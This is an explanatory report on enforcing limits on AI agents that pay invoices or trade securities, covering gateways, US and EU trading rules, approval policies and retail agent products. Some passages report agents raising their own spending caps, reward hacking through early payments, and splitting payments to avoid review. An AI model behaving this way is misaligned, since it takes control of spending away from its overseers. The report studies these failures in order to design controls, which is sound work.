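AWS recommends separate budgets for each cycle, each task and each day. For the payment agent, these might be $5,000 per payment, $10,000 per batch of invoices and $25,000 per day. A loop within one batch would then stop after two $5,000 payments, whereas the daily cap alone would allow five.

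AWS also recommends slowing an agent down as it approaches its budget. Suppose the gateway lets the first $15,000 of the day through at full speed and then allows only one payment an hour. A faulty agent that tries to pay $5,000 every two seconds reaches $15,000 in four seconds, but takes about two more hours to reach $25,000. That gives someone time to stop the last two payments, while legitimate payments on a busy day continue at a slower pace. AWS still recommends automatic cutoffs for runaway sessions. Again, this is a vendor's advice on using its own products, not a test of them.

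A gateway can enforce a combined limit across many agents, which separate wallets for each agent cannot do. It can also check payments against the firm's own records, such as its approved suppliers and open purchase orders. If the agent tries to pay $40,000 for the $4,000 invoice, a gateway with access to the purchase order can block the payment even if it is under the account's cap.

The gateway can only check what passes through it. If the agent also has a company card number, it can pay by card and the gateway will have no record of the payment. Zhu and Wang's proof in the previous section depends on closing every such route. The simplest way to close them is for the gateway to hold the only passwords and keys that can move money, as Fireblocks does with the wallet's private key.

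### The US market access rule

US securities law puts this gateway at the broker. Only members and subscribers of an exchange can send it orders, and each broker does so under its own identifier. Before 2011, some brokers let customers use that identifier to send orders to an exchange without going through the broker's systems. Some of these brokers applied no checks, an arrangement called "naked" access, while others relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

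The SEC (2010) illustrated the danger with a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody detects the problem for two minutes, the algorithm sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million, and the broker is legally responsible for all of them.

Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, ended naked access. It covers a broker's own trading as well as its customers', and brokers had to comply from July 2011. Under its financial requirements, a broker must block two kinds of orders before they reach the exchange: those that would exceed credit or capital thresholds the broker has set in advance, and those that appear erroneous, for example because the price has no reasonable relation to the market price.

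The two checks catch different errors. Suppose the broker allows the fund in the example up to $50 million of exposure. The mistyped purchase of 200,000 shares costs $10 million, well within this credit threshold, which is meant to protect the broker from a customer who cannot pay. To catch the typing error, the broker needs a check on whether the order is unusually large for this customer or this stock.

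The rule also requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control." Otherwise, a customer who wanted to trade more could raise the limit. A narrow exception lets the broker assign specific controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to apply them. This can be the case when the customer deals directly with the person behind the order.

The rule sets no dollar amounts. It requires controls that are "reasonably designed," an annual review of how well they work, and an annual certification by the broker's chief executive. A threshold still has to be connected to the software that sends orders, and Knight's $2 million limit was not. The rule does not appear to have changed in 2025 or 2026.

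### European controls on algorithmic trading

The EU regulation is more specific about which checks a firm must run. Article 15 of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 lists five automatic controls. The firm applies four of them as an order leaves for the exchange, and the fifth counts how often a strategy has run. Each firm sets its own limits under the regulation, so the limits in the table below are illustrative.

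| Control | What it restricts | Error it would stop in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Price of an order | The program offers $500 for a $50 share, outside a permitted range of $45 to $55 |
| Maximum order value | Money value of one order | The program fails to split the purchase and sends one $1 million order, above a $50,000 cap |
| Maximum order volume | Number of shares in one order | The same error, when a faulty price feed makes the order look cheap |
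| Message limit | Number of orders, changes and cancellations sent | The program places and cancels the same order thousands of times without buying anything |
| Repeated execution throttle | Number of times a strategy runs | The program starts the whole purchase again each time it finishes |

A limit on the number of shares is useful alongside a limit on value because it can be checked without a price. At Citigroup, a missing price concealed the value of the whole basket, but the number of units was on the form from the start.

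The regulation also requires the firm to count each order against these limits as soon as it sends the order, without waiting for a trade. This has much the same effect as reserving money before a payment.

The same regulation requires a *kill function*, which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. A kill function cannot reverse completed trades. The firm also has to shut off the faulty program, which can otherwise replace the cancelled orders within seconds.

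Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the triggering event. At the rate in the SEC's example, an algorithm could send 5,000 orders worth $30 million in that time, so monitoring that meets the legal standard is still too slow to replace checks before an order goes out.

Like the US rule, the regulation covers firms that give clients direct access to an exchange. A client's orders must pass through limits that the firm controls, separate from any the client applies. The firm may use another company's software or the exchange's tools to apply its limits, but only the firm may set or change them, and it remains responsible for whether they work.

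### Who can raise a trading limit?

Under ESMA's February 2026 guidance, a block that a trader or trading desk can override is not a hard block. Traders should also be unable to get around the block by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones. Any change to the limit should involve the firm's risk management and compliance staff. The guidance is not binding, although the regulation behind it is.

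The guidance also covers software that a firm buys or rents. The firm remains responsible for the limits and must be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. This matters for AI agents, which often run on another company's model and servers, because the firm does not control the limit if only the supplier can stop the agent.

Some firms use AI to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm turns into orders without human involvement. The regulation does not mention AI, but ESMA asks firms setting order limits to consider the full range of signals their algorithms might receive. Limits set this way still apply when the AI produces an unexpected signal.

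In practice, responsibility for limits is not always clear. According to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed firms' algorithmic trading in August 2025 and found that some had not properly defined who was responsible for the controls before and after a trade. The UK kept the EU regulation when it left the EU, but its regulators can now amend their version. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, planned to ask a number of firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026 for their validation reports, which are annual self-assessments of their trading systems.

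### What an exchange can check

Exchanges run their own checks on each incoming order. In the UK, the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires price collars and limits on the value and number of shares in a single order. Traders cannot change these limits, so the limits still work if a firm's own controls have failed completely.

But the exchange receives only the orders, not the plan behind them. In the example, it receives orders for 200 shares and cannot tell whether the fund manager wanted 20,000 shares or 200,000. If the broker divides the orders among four exchanges, each receives about a quarter of them. Knight's small orders would also have passed a limit on the size of a single order.

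The exchange's limits also have to suit all its members. A $5 million order may be disastrous for a small fund but routine for a large bank, so a limit that protected the fund would block the bank's normal business. ESMA therefore says that firms may not rely solely on an exchange's controls. ESMA has also drafted rules that would add requirements for circuit breakers on exchanges, according to CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*, but circuit breakers respond to price movements across a market, not to one firm's error.

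### Limits in the payment network

Payment networks also have limited information to check. A card company or bank can check the amount, the account and the recipient, but it does not normally have the invoice. The basic check on a blockchain is even simpler, confirming that the sender has the money and has signed the transfer with the right key. Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer met both conditions.

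Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations, suggests using this part of the system to control AI agents more broadly. His post gives his own views, not the Bank's. He proposes possible measures including compulsory registration of agent-controlled wallets, caps on the value or number of their payments, and a way to cut off agents in high-risk situations. People would keep their existing freedom to pay.

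His argument relies on a comparison with controls on the chips used to train AI models. Governments can control chips because they can detect and count them, and because only a few companies make them. Similarly, a few banks and card networks handle a large share of payments, and the law already makes them block payments that violate sanctions or money-laundering rules. If an agent needs money to hire people or buy computing power, cutting off its payments would limit what it can do. Regulators could also relax the restrictions later if the risks proved smaller than they had feared.

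The proposal has several likely drawbacks, which Denton does not estimate. A network would first have to distinguish an agent's payments from a person's. An agent that buys groceries with its owner's card looks much like the owner, and Denton himself expects the two to become harder to tell apart. A system strict enough to catch agents whose owners had not registered them would also block some people by mistake.

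Registration also has to identify who owns each wallet, because otherwise an operator could get around a cap by opening more wallets. With 50 wallets capped at $1,000 a day each, an operator can spend $50,000 a day. No single cap suits every agent, either. A cap of $1,000 is generous for an agent that buys groceries but would stop the business agent from paying its $4,000 invoice. To set a cap for each use, the network would need much more information about its customers' businesses, which would be expensive to collect and would raise privacy concerns.

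A mistake in a card network's own limits would also affect many firms. If the network accidentally set the cap to zero for every registered agent, thousands of firms would stop paying at once, whereas the same mistake by one firm would delay payment to that firm's suppliers.

Cryptocurrency offers a way around the proposal. Denton answers that most economic activity still depends on the regulated financial system, so authorities could monitor the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Such monitoring might restrain an agent that needs to buy things over a long period, but it comes too late to stop a single mistaken transfer like Lobstar Wilde's.

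The proposal is therefore more promising for restraining agents whose owners cannot or will not control them. For ordinary errors, a firm can set a much tighter limit at its own gateway because it knows what its payments are for.

### When the check is unavailable

If a limit is enforced outside the agent, the agent may lose contact with it. When the limit service crashes or the connection fails, the firm can either refuse every action until the service returns (*failing closed*) or let actions through without a check (*failing open*).

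For payments, the harm from failing closed is usually a delay. The firm in the previous section made 1,000 payments a day, or about 42 an hour. If each delayed payment costs $2 in staff time and annoyance, an hour's outage costs about $83. If the firm fails open instead, a fault during that hour could empty a $100,000 account. The expected costs are equal if about one outage in 1,200 coincides with such a fault.

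Outages and faults would rarely coincide if they were unrelated, but an agent stuck in a loop can overload the limit service with requests, and an attacker who wants to get past a limit has a reason to disable it. If even one outage in 100 has a cause like this, failing open costs an average of $1,000 per outage, about 12 times the cost of waiting.

In trading, stopping can itself be dangerous. Suppose the fund's program buys $1 million of shares and is about to sell futures to protect against a fall in the market. If the limit service fails between the two steps and trading stops, the fund is left with unprotected shares. A 3 percent fall would cost it $30,000.

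The European Commission's regulation requires firms to plan for such failures, but it does not explicitly specify whether to fail open or closed. Firms must have arrangements for unavailable systems and for managing outstanding orders and positions by other means, and they must be able to shut down their algorithms without disrupting the market. However, ESMA says that every order sent to an exchange must go through the pre-trade checks, which seems to rule out failing open for new orders. The US rule seems to rule it out too, because it requires checks before an order reaches the exchange.

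A firm can fail closed without freezing everything. It can let the program cancel unfilled orders while blocking new ones, and have a trader complete the hedge through another system that has its own limits. Allowing the program to send only trades that "reduce risk" can be unsafe, because the program needs an accurate record of its current position to identify those trades, and the outage may have left its records out of date.

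A firm can also give each gateway a small allowance so that small payments continue during an outage while large ones wait. Suppose the central service controls a cap of $25,000 a day and sets aside $5,000 for the gateway in advance. If the connection breaks, the gateway can approve up to $5,000 in payments by itself and must then stop. The central service treats that $5,000 as already spent until the connection returns, so the total cannot exceed $25,000.

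The same choice arises when data is missing, even if the limit service is running. If a price feed fails, the service cannot calculate an order's value or compare it with the cap. Citigroup's system responded to the missing price with a warning that the trader could dismiss. A service that fails closed would treat an unknown value as too high and hold the order until the price returned.

An inner check can safely fail open if a hard limit further out fails closed. For example, Fireblocks' agent has a setting that lets it skip the balance check and try to pay anyway. The spending limits still apply, because Fireblocks has to approve and sign the payment. If the agent cannot reach Fireblocks, it gets no signature and cannot pay.

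## How do permissions and escalation turn a policy into a working control?

Firms usually write their policies as sentences, such as "Large or unusual payments need approval." A finance clerk can follow this policy by using judgment and asking a colleague. Software at an enforcement point can compare a payment with a number or a list, but it cannot enforce this policy, which lacks a threshold for "large," criteria for "unusual," and a named approver.

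The sentence sets no dollar threshold, so "large" could mean $2,000 or $20,000. It does not identify the counterparties that would make a payment unusual. It sets no period for totaling payments, so an agent could split a $9,000 invoice into two payments of $4,500 and avoid review. It names no approver, so the employee who ordered the goods might be able to approve the bill. It also sets no default for an approval request that nobody answers.

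A policy document has no effect on an agent unless something in the path of the agent's actions enforces the policy. Aldridge and Krawciw call this gap the "compliance-as-PDF problem." KPMG's *Your money, their agent* recommends that firms limit an agent's actions, counterparties, speed and amounts, and have a person approve the riskiest actions. The firm still has to decide who approves them and what happens by default.

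A version that software can enforce is longer:

*The system holds any payment that would bring the total paid to one supplier in 24 hours above $5,000. It also holds a supplier's first invoice, and any invoice more than twice as large as the supplier's previous largest. The finance manager approves or rejects the payment. If nobody answers by the end of the next working day, the system cancels it.*

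If two programmers implemented this version independently, they would build much the same control, which is a good test of whether a policy is specific enough.

### A policy for an invoice-paying agent

The table below gives a fuller policy for the agent that pays suppliers from an account holding $100,000. The firm's gateway runs all the checks and holds the only credentials that can move the money. The amounts are illustrative.

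| Policy statement | Setting | What happens on a breach | Who decides | Who may change the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent only pays invoices | Dollar transfers from one account; no cards, loans or changes to supplier records | Gateway refuses | Nobody can approve an exception | Finance director and risk manager together |
| We pay only suppliers we have checked | Recipient's account number must be on the approved list | Gateway refuses | Purchasing team, by checking the supplier and updating the list | Two members of the purchasing team, for the list |
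| We pay only what we owe | Earlier payments on the order + this payment ≤ the order | Gateway refuses | Purchasing team, by correcting the order | Finance director and risk manager together |
| Large payments need approval | More than $5,000 to one supplier in any 24 hours | Gateway holds the payment | Finance manager | Finance director and risk manager together |
| Unusual payments need approval | A supplier's first invoice, or one more than twice its previous largest | Gateway holds the payment | Finance manager | Finance director and risk manager together |
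| Total spending has a limit | $25,000 in any 24 hours | Gateway holds this payment and all later ones | Finance director | Finance director and risk manager together |
| Silence is not approval | No answer by the end of the next working day | Gateway cancels the payment | The approver, or a deputy after four hours | Finance director and risk manager together |

"Unusual" is the hardest word to turn into a setting. The rule in the table will hold a legitimate first order from a new supplier, and it will miss a normal-sized invoice for goods that never arrived. The firm can add more rules, but each one sends more payments to the finance manager.

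### Three payments

By Tuesday morning, the agent has paid other suppliers $6,000 in the past 24 hours. It then submits three invoices, one after another. The gateway first checks the rules that can block a payment, so nobody spends time approving one that cannot go ahead.

| Check | $4,000 for packaging | $9,000 for a motor | $3,000 for cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a permitted kind of action? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
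| Is the recipient's account on the list? | Yes | Yes | No: refuse |
| Does the order cover the payment? | Yes, $4,000 | Yes, $9,000 | Not reached |
| Total to this supplier in 24 hours | $4,000: pass | $9,000: hold | Not reached |
| Supplier's previous largest invoice | $3,500: pass | $7,000: pass | Not reached |
| Total to all suppliers in 24 hours | $10,000: pass | $19,000: pass | Not reached |
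| Result | Executed | Held for the finance manager | Refused |

The packaging invoice needs no one's attention. The gateway reserves $4,000 of the day's allowance, sends the payment and records it as spent.

The motor costs more than $5,000, so the gateway holds the payment and sends the finance manager a request. She approves it two hours later. The gateway then repeats every check before paying, because the situation may have changed during the wait. If the agent had paid another $8,000 in the meantime, the motor would bring the total to $27,000, and the payment would also need the finance director's approval. The finance manager's approval covers only this amount to this account, so the agent must request approval again if it changes either one.

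The cleaning company is a regular supplier and its bill is an ordinary size, but the invoice has a new bank account number. The change could be genuine, or a fraudster could have altered the invoice. The gateway refuses the payment instead of holding it for approval, because the finance manager couldn't tell the difference from a screen and might approve it out of habit. Someone on the purchasing team calls the company on a phone number the firm already has. If the new account is genuine, two members of the team update the list and the agent can resubmit the invoice.

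### What permissions, caps and escalation each contribute

Permissions determine which actions an agent can take. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools that let an agent look up prices and positions and review, place or cancel an order for shares. None of these tools sends money out of the account. The page also restricts agents to "long" orders, which rules out selling borrowed shares and the unlimited loss that can follow. However, permissions can widen later. Finder, a product comparison site, lists options and cryptocurrency among the assets that Robinhood's agents can trade, so a customer relying on the original restriction would need to check whether it still applied.

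Caps limit how much an agent can do with the actions it is permitted to take, and escalation determines what happens when an action reaches a cap. The three invoices show why the firm needs all of these controls.

The $3,000 cleaning payment is below every cap, so without the permission that restricts recipients, it would go to the new account. If the account belonged to a fraudster, more altered invoices could follow, totaling up to $25,000 a day.

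Without caps, a typing error could cost far more. If someone enters the order for the motor as $90,000 instead of $9,000 and the supplier's invoice repeats the figure, the permissions and the consistency constraint still allow the payment, because the supplier is on the list and the invoice matches the order. No threshold exists to trigger escalation either.

Without escalation, the gateway would block the genuine $9,000 payment. The firm needs its motor, so somebody would probably raise the cap to $10,000 and leave it there. Every payment between $5,000 and $10,000 would then go out without review.

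Some harmful behavior satisfies all the rules. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that controls of this kind do not evaluate intent, so they cannot catch *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on its assigned goal. If the developers reward the invoice agent for collecting early-payment discounts, it may learn to pay before the goods have arrived. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, similarly warned in its 2026 regulatory report that a poorly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm the investor, according to the Finder guide that Boston 25 News carried. Requiring the warehouse to confirm delivery before payment would stop the early payments, but someone would have to foresee the problem to write that rule.

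### Too many reviews

Escalation works only if the approver has time to review each payment. In the earlier example of a firm that makes 1,000 payments a day, a cap of $500 sends 100 of them to a person. If a careful review takes six minutes, that is ten hours of work a day. A finance manager who can spare one hour a day has 36 seconds for each payment.

Errors are also rare. If one payment in 10,000 is wrong, a manager who reviews 100 a day will see an error about once in 100 days. A person who almost never finds anything wrong is likely to stop looking, much as the Citigroup trader overrode hundreds of warnings with one click. A higher cap can make the remaining reviews more useful. With a cap of $5,000, the same manager would have ten reviews a day and six minutes for each.

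A fault can also flood the approver with requests. If the agent suddenly submits 200 payments that need approval, someone should stop the agent before working through the queue. The gateway can do this automatically by refusing new requests from an agent that already has, say, 20 waiting.

Agents may also learn to avoid review. KPMG lists many small transfers just under a threshold as a warning sign of financial crime, but an agent could produce the same pattern without criminal intent. If held payments take a day and small ones take a second, splitting an invoice gets it paid sooner. The policy above catches two $4,500 payments to one supplier on the same day because it adds them together. It would miss them if the agent sent them two days apart, so the firm might check a weekly total as well.

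### What the approver sees

An approver can catch only the errors that are visible in the request. If the agent writes the request, it will repeat any mistake it has already made. Lobstar Wilde, for example, would probably have described a gift of about $300. A request that the wallet software generated from the transaction itself would have shown 52 million tokens, the entire holding.

The gateway should therefore take the amount and account number from the payment it is about to send, and the order and payment history from the firm's own records. The request should also state which rule caused the hold, such as "Total to this supplier is $9,000; limit is $5,000", because "Approve payment?" alone gives the finance manager nothing to check. The request can include the agent's explanation if it labels it as the agent's.

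Robinhood's in-house assistant follows part of this design. Under the *Cortex Agreement*, the assistant fills in an order ticket based on its interpretation of the customer's request. No order is placed until the customer has reviewed the price, quantity, order type and fees and pressed the final confirmation button. A customer who remembers the original request can compare it with the ticket.

Confirmation inside a chat is less reliable because it may depend on which AI model the customer uses. Coinbase tested how several models place orders through its service for agents. Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT created the order in a single turn. Coinbase also found that less capable models sometimes ordered the wrong product, and it advises customers to tell these models to ask for confirmation first. That advice is useful, but it relies on the same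 model that might make the mistake to follow the instruction.

### When nobody answers

A request may arrive when the approver is asleep, on leave or busy. The firm has to choose in advance whether the system then pays, keeps waiting or cancels.

If the system pays when nobody answers a request, the approval step only delays the payment. A fraudster could send an invoice on the Friday before a long weekend and wait for the deadline to pass. Waiting indefinitely is safer, but the supplier goes unpaid and nobody may notice. If the system instead cancels the request for the $9,000 motor and the supplier charges a 2 percent late fee, the firm loses $180. That is small compared with a wrongful payment of $9,000, provided the supplier will wait and the firm does not urgently need the motor.

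In the policy above, a deputy can decide after four hours, so fewer requests reach the deadline. The deputy needs the same information and authority as the finance manager, and should not be the employee who ordered the goods. When the gateway cancels a payment, it should notify someone, or the agent may submit the same invoice again each morning.

For some actions, the safe default is to let the agent proceed. Coinbase's spending limits never block an agent from cancelling an order or closing a position, so a customer does not have to wait for permission to get out of a falling investment. However, an agent with a $1,000 limit per order can also sell a $50,000 position by mistake.

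### Who can give the approval

An approval is meaningful only if the approver gave it. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found in *I-HITL* that AI agents in tests sometimes raised their own spending caps when they could reach the approval channel. A firm should therefore send all approval requests, including requests to change a limit, to a device and an account that the agent cannot use. Otherwise, a hard limit that requires a person's approval holds only if the agent chooses to seek that approval.

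### Why the agent's builders should not set its limits alone

A team that builds a payment agent has reasons to want generous limits. Managers may judge the team by how many invoices the agent pays without help, and every held payment lowers that number. The agent's losses, meanwhile, may appear in another department's accounts. The team may also build the same wrong assumption into the agent and the limit. If its members believe that all invoices are in dollars, the agent may treat a payment of 9,000 British pounds as $9,000, and the cap will check the wrong figure.

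The firm should involve the agent's builders because they know what the agent normally does. They can propose a limit based on past payments, the finance director can decide how much the firm can afford to lose, and a risk manager who does not depend on the agent's success can approve the limit.

Aldridge and Krawciw want the same independence for a model's goals. They argue that a *reward function*, the mathematical expression of what a model should achieve, needs the same review and approval as any other risk policy. In fraud detection, the equivalent is a pair of costs. Let *c*_FN be the cost of approving a fraudulent transaction and *c*_FP the cost of declining a legitimate one. A model that minimizes the expected cost declines a transaction when the probability of fraud is greater than

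*c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN)

If a missed fraud costs $200 and a wrongful decline costs $50, the model declines any payment with more than a 20 percent chance of being fraudulent. But fraud losses appear on a statement, while the cost of annoying a customer is delayed and hard to measure. A team judged on fraud losses might count that cost as only $5. The threshold then falls to about 2.4 percent, and the model declines payments that are 97 percent likely to be legitimate while still performing well by the team's measure.

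Aldridge and Krawciw therefore propose that firms document both costs before deploying the model and each time they retrain it, and that people outside the team responsible for its accuracy approve the documented costs. They also call for checking whether wrongful declines fall more heavily on groups that the law protects from discrimination.

KPMG recommends a single executive owner for agents, with authority across product, engineering, risk and compliance. This makes it clear who is responsible when something goes wrong, but the owner should still need a second person's approval to raise a limit. Lowering a limit can require less approval. Anyone on duty should be able to cut the invoice agent's cap to zero, because a mistaken cut usually only delays payments.

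### Keeping a record of changes

*Version control* means keeping every past version of a setting along with who changed it and when. For the invoice agent, one entry might be:

*Version 14. Approval threshold per supplier raised from $5,000 to $8,000. Proposed by the finance director, approved by the risk manager, 1 December. Reason: year-end orders. Returns to $5,000 on 5 January.*

The end date matters because people forget temporary changes. Citigroup, for example, never reviewed the price control it had loosened during the pandemic. If the gateway restores the old limit automatically, nobody has to remember to do it, and anyone who wants to keep the higher limit has to justify it again.

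Each payment record should include the policy version in force at the time. If the agent pays $7,000 without approval on 20 December, an investigator reviewing the payment in February can then see that version 14 allowed it. Without the version number, the payment would look like a failure of the $5,000 limit.

KPMG recommends immutable logs, which no one can alter afterwards. The log should also be stored where the agent cannot write to it, or a faulty agent could damage the evidence of its mistakes. Logging is not always on by default. Webull's documentation for Singapore customers lists the audit log file for its AI agent connection as disabled unless the customer chooses a location for it.

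### Controls in retail products

Customers who connect an AI agent to a brokerage account write a small policy like the invoice policy, but they can choose only from the settings the brokerage allows.

On 27 May, Robinhood (2026) opened its service to agents with one product for trading and another for card purchases. The trading agent can trade only in its own account, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can read the balances, positions and account numbers of all the customer's other Robinhood accounts. The customer can review trades first, but can also tell the agent to trade without confirmation. Finder reports that approvals are on by default for agents that customers build inside Robinhood's own app.

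The card has a stricter design. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* explains that customers can approve each purchase in the company's banking app. Customers who turn off approvals must set a monthly limit, so at least one of the two controls is always on. The monthly limit does not cap individual purchases, so without approvals, one mistaken purchase can use all of a $1,000 limit.

Public, another US brokerage, asks for the customer's approval at the start. Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, an AI model translates the customer's instructions into transactions, which the customer reviews and confirms. The agent then runs without advance alerts or further confirmation. SoFi's Composer works similarly. AI helps the customer write trading rules, which the system then executes automatically, according to PYMNTS's *SoFi Ventures Into AI Investing With Composer Acquisition*. SoFi (2026)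 says customers can test a strategy before using it.

An approved rule prevents an AI model from improvising each trade, but a mistake in the rule repeats every time it runs. If a customer wants to invest $500 only once when a fund falls 2 percent, but the rule buys $500 every day the fund falls 2 percent, the customer has to notice the difference on the confirmation screen. A rolling cap would limit how much the rule invests if the customer misses it.

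Of these products, Coinbase's has the most detailed limits. Customers can set a maximum for each order and for all orders in any 24 hours. Coinbase enforces both on its own servers, where the agent cannot change them, and refuses any order whose value it cannot determine. No tool lets an agent withdraw money. But the spending limits are optional, and without them orders have no cap. They were also missing at launch, when BeInCrypto's *Coinbase Opens Crypto Trading to AI Agents Through New Tool* described maximum trade sizes and spending caps as upcoming.

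Coinbase's limits have other gaps. The company values a market order when the agent submits it, so the order can cost more than the estimate. Customers can restrict an agent to a separate portfolio only for ordinary cryptocurrency trading, and agents that trade US futures must use the customer's default portfolio. Agents can also buy market data for up to $5 per payment. Coinbase warns that if an agent is told to keep to a total research budget, its servers do not enforce that budget.

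Webull offers a connection that runs on the customer's computer. By default, it caps each order at $10,000 and 1,000 units and does not restrict which securities the agent may trade. Unlike Coinbase's optional caps, these default caps protect customers who never open the settings. But the settings are stored on the customer's computer, so they offer less protection against an agent that can change files there. Webull also runs a hosted version, in which customers authorize access by account and by capability.

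Circle's *Agent wallets* describes daily or monthly spending limits for payment agents, along with lists of permitted and blocked addresses. These correspond to the caps and the approved-supplier list in the invoice policy.

### Who bears the loss

The firms' controls differ, but their terms leave losses from an agent's mistakes largely or entirely with the customer.

| Product | When the customer approves | Main limit | Terms on losses |
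|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | Before each trade, unless the customer has told the agent not to ask | Money in a separate account | Customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades |
| Robinhood Agentic Credit Card | Before each purchase, if the customer chooses | Monthly limit, compulsory without approvals | Customer is solely responsible for transactions |
| Public | Once, when activating the agent | The instructions the customer confirmed | Customer is responsible for losses; the agreement caps Public's remaining liability |
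| Coinbase for Agents | Depends on the AI app and the instructions | Optional caps per order and per 24 hours | Customer is solely responsible for reviewing and authorizing trades |
| Webull, local version | Depends on the customer's setup | Caps per order | Customer is solely responsible for verifying orders |

Webull's term comes from the disclaimer in its launch announcement, which TMCnet (2026) published. tastytrade, another US brokerage, goes into more detail and makes customers responsible for how they configure the connection, any unattended trading, and every order. It also warns that customers may lose more than they invested, so an account balance does not always limit their losses.

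A customer might recover little under Public's agreement, which excludes damages related to the agent's inputs and outputs and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a customer who had paid $100 could recover at most $100, even after losing $20,000. Completed transactions are final, and the customer is responsible for pausing a faulty agent. These exclusions apply only as far as the law permits.

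Business customers face similar terms. AWS's *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions* makes businesses that use its agent payment service solely responsible for transactions, disputes and safeguards.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer when a brokerage fails and assets are missing, but it does not cover a bad or unintended trade at a brokerage that is still in business, as the guide in Boston 25 News explains.

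The firms can reasonably argue that customers should bear some of the losses. Robinhood does not build, supervise or audit the outside agents that its customers connect, and a customer who chooses an unreliable agent is better placed to avoid the loss. But a brokerage controls the limits on its own servers and can earn money from an agent's trades without paying for the mistakes, so it has less reason to make strict limits the default. Customers therefore have reason to look first for caps that the provider enforces, because an offer to investigate errors is weaker protection. Robinhood says its support team can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did and help resolve disputes, but that is not a promise of compensation.

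The law may eventually shift some of the cost. KPMG expects disputes over payments that a customer's agent authorized but the customer rejects, including under Regulation E, the US rule on mistaken and unauthorized transfers. In June, US Representatives Foster and Sherman (2026) asked the SEC when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether agents, or the people who provide or control them, would have to act in the user's best interest.

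### How many firms have such controls?

The available evidence is weak, but it suggests that many financial firms have not yet written rules for AI agents. Aldridge and Krawciw report a May 2026 LinkedIn poll in which 88 percent of finance professionals said they had no operational governance framework for agentic AI. None said they were unaware of such AI in their institution or industry.

The respondents chose to take part, so the figure may not represent the industry. Aldridge and Krawciw think the true gap is probably wider, because people who follow AI closely were more likely to answer. But the figure could overstate the gap if people worried about their firm's lack of rules were especially keen to respond. Some respondents may work at firms that do not use agents yet and have no immediate need for a framework.

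Aldridge and Krawciw also examined regulatory filings from 100 of the largest US money managers. Seventy-five disclosed some use of AI, and 24 of those disclosed a formal governance policy. The filings are better evidence than the poll because they cover identifiable firms, but the figures are for disclosures, not working controls. Some of the other 51 managers may have had a policy they did not mention, or order limits that would also stop an AI agent. Any of the 24 could have a policy that no software enforces.

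## How can a limit itself go wrong, and how is it tested?

A firm that has turned its policy into enforced settings can still get a setting wrong. A cap may have been set at the wrong value, or prices may have changed since it was set. It may appear on a settings page with no software enforcing it. Even a correct cap may block a payment that the firm badly needs to make. These faults are hard to notice because most limits have nothing to block on most days, so a faulty limit looks the same as a working one.

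### A price cap that caused liquidations

On 10 March 2026, a safeguard on Aave, blockchain software that lends cryptocurrency against collateral, caused about $26 million of liquidations. When a borrower's debt grows too large relative to the collateral, anyone may *liquidate* the loan by repaying part of the debt and taking collateral at a discount.

The collateral in this case was wstETH, a token that slowly rises in value against a related token, stETH, as it earns a yield. Someone who could push up the reported exchange rate might borrow more than the collateral was worth, so Aave caps the rate it accepts. The cap starts from a past exchange rate and grows at a fixed pace:

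*cap = reference rate × (1 + yearly growth allowance × years since the reference date)*

Chaos Labs, the risk manager that supplied the settings, explained the failure in its *Post-Mortem*. Chaos Labs' program tried to update the reference rate to about 1.2282, the exchange rate seven days earlier. The old reference rate was about 1.1572, and Aave's code let it rise by no more than 3 percent every three days, so it reached only 1.1919. The reference date had no such restriction and moved to seven days earlier, as planned. The formula then added seven days of growth to 1.1919 instead of 1.2282, which gave a cap of about 1.1939. That was roughly 2.85 percent below the true rate, and Aave valued the collateral at the cap.

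Borrowers near the liquidation threshold crossed it even though the market had not changed. Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts and gained about 499 ETH, somewhat under $1 million. The next day, TokenLogic's *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) put the refunds owed to borrowers at 512.19 ETH. After recoveries, the net cost to Aave's community treasury was 357.56 ETH.

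An older reference date would have avoided the problem. LlamaRisk, another risk adviser to Aave, later published figures for wstETH on other blockchains that imply a growth allowance of about 9.7 percent a year. If the same allowance applied here, a reference rate of 1.1919 with a date about four months back would have produced the intended cap.

In a follow-up, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the operator but described the incident as a narrow edge case. The reference rate had gone more than a year without an update, so it needed to move by 6.1 percent, compared with less than 0.1 percent in a normal week. LlamaRisk replied that this was the program's first update and that the 3 percent rule was fixed and publicly known, so a trial run on a copy of the live system would have exposed the fault. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* reports that Chaos Labs' founder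 cited more than 1,200 earlier updates by the company's systems without an incident, but that record is weak evidence about a new program. LlamaRisk's argument is stronger, since the same inputs would have produced the same bad cap every time.

### Wrong values and wrong units

People soon complain about a cap that is too low, because it blocks genuine payments, but they may not notice one that is too high until a large error gets through.

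Some of Merrill Lynch's limits were too high to stop erroneous orders. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so an order for 63 times the daily volume could pass. Erroneous orders from the firm disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and two stocks briefly fell by 99 percent. After the investigation began, Merrill Lynch cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000. It paid a $12.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

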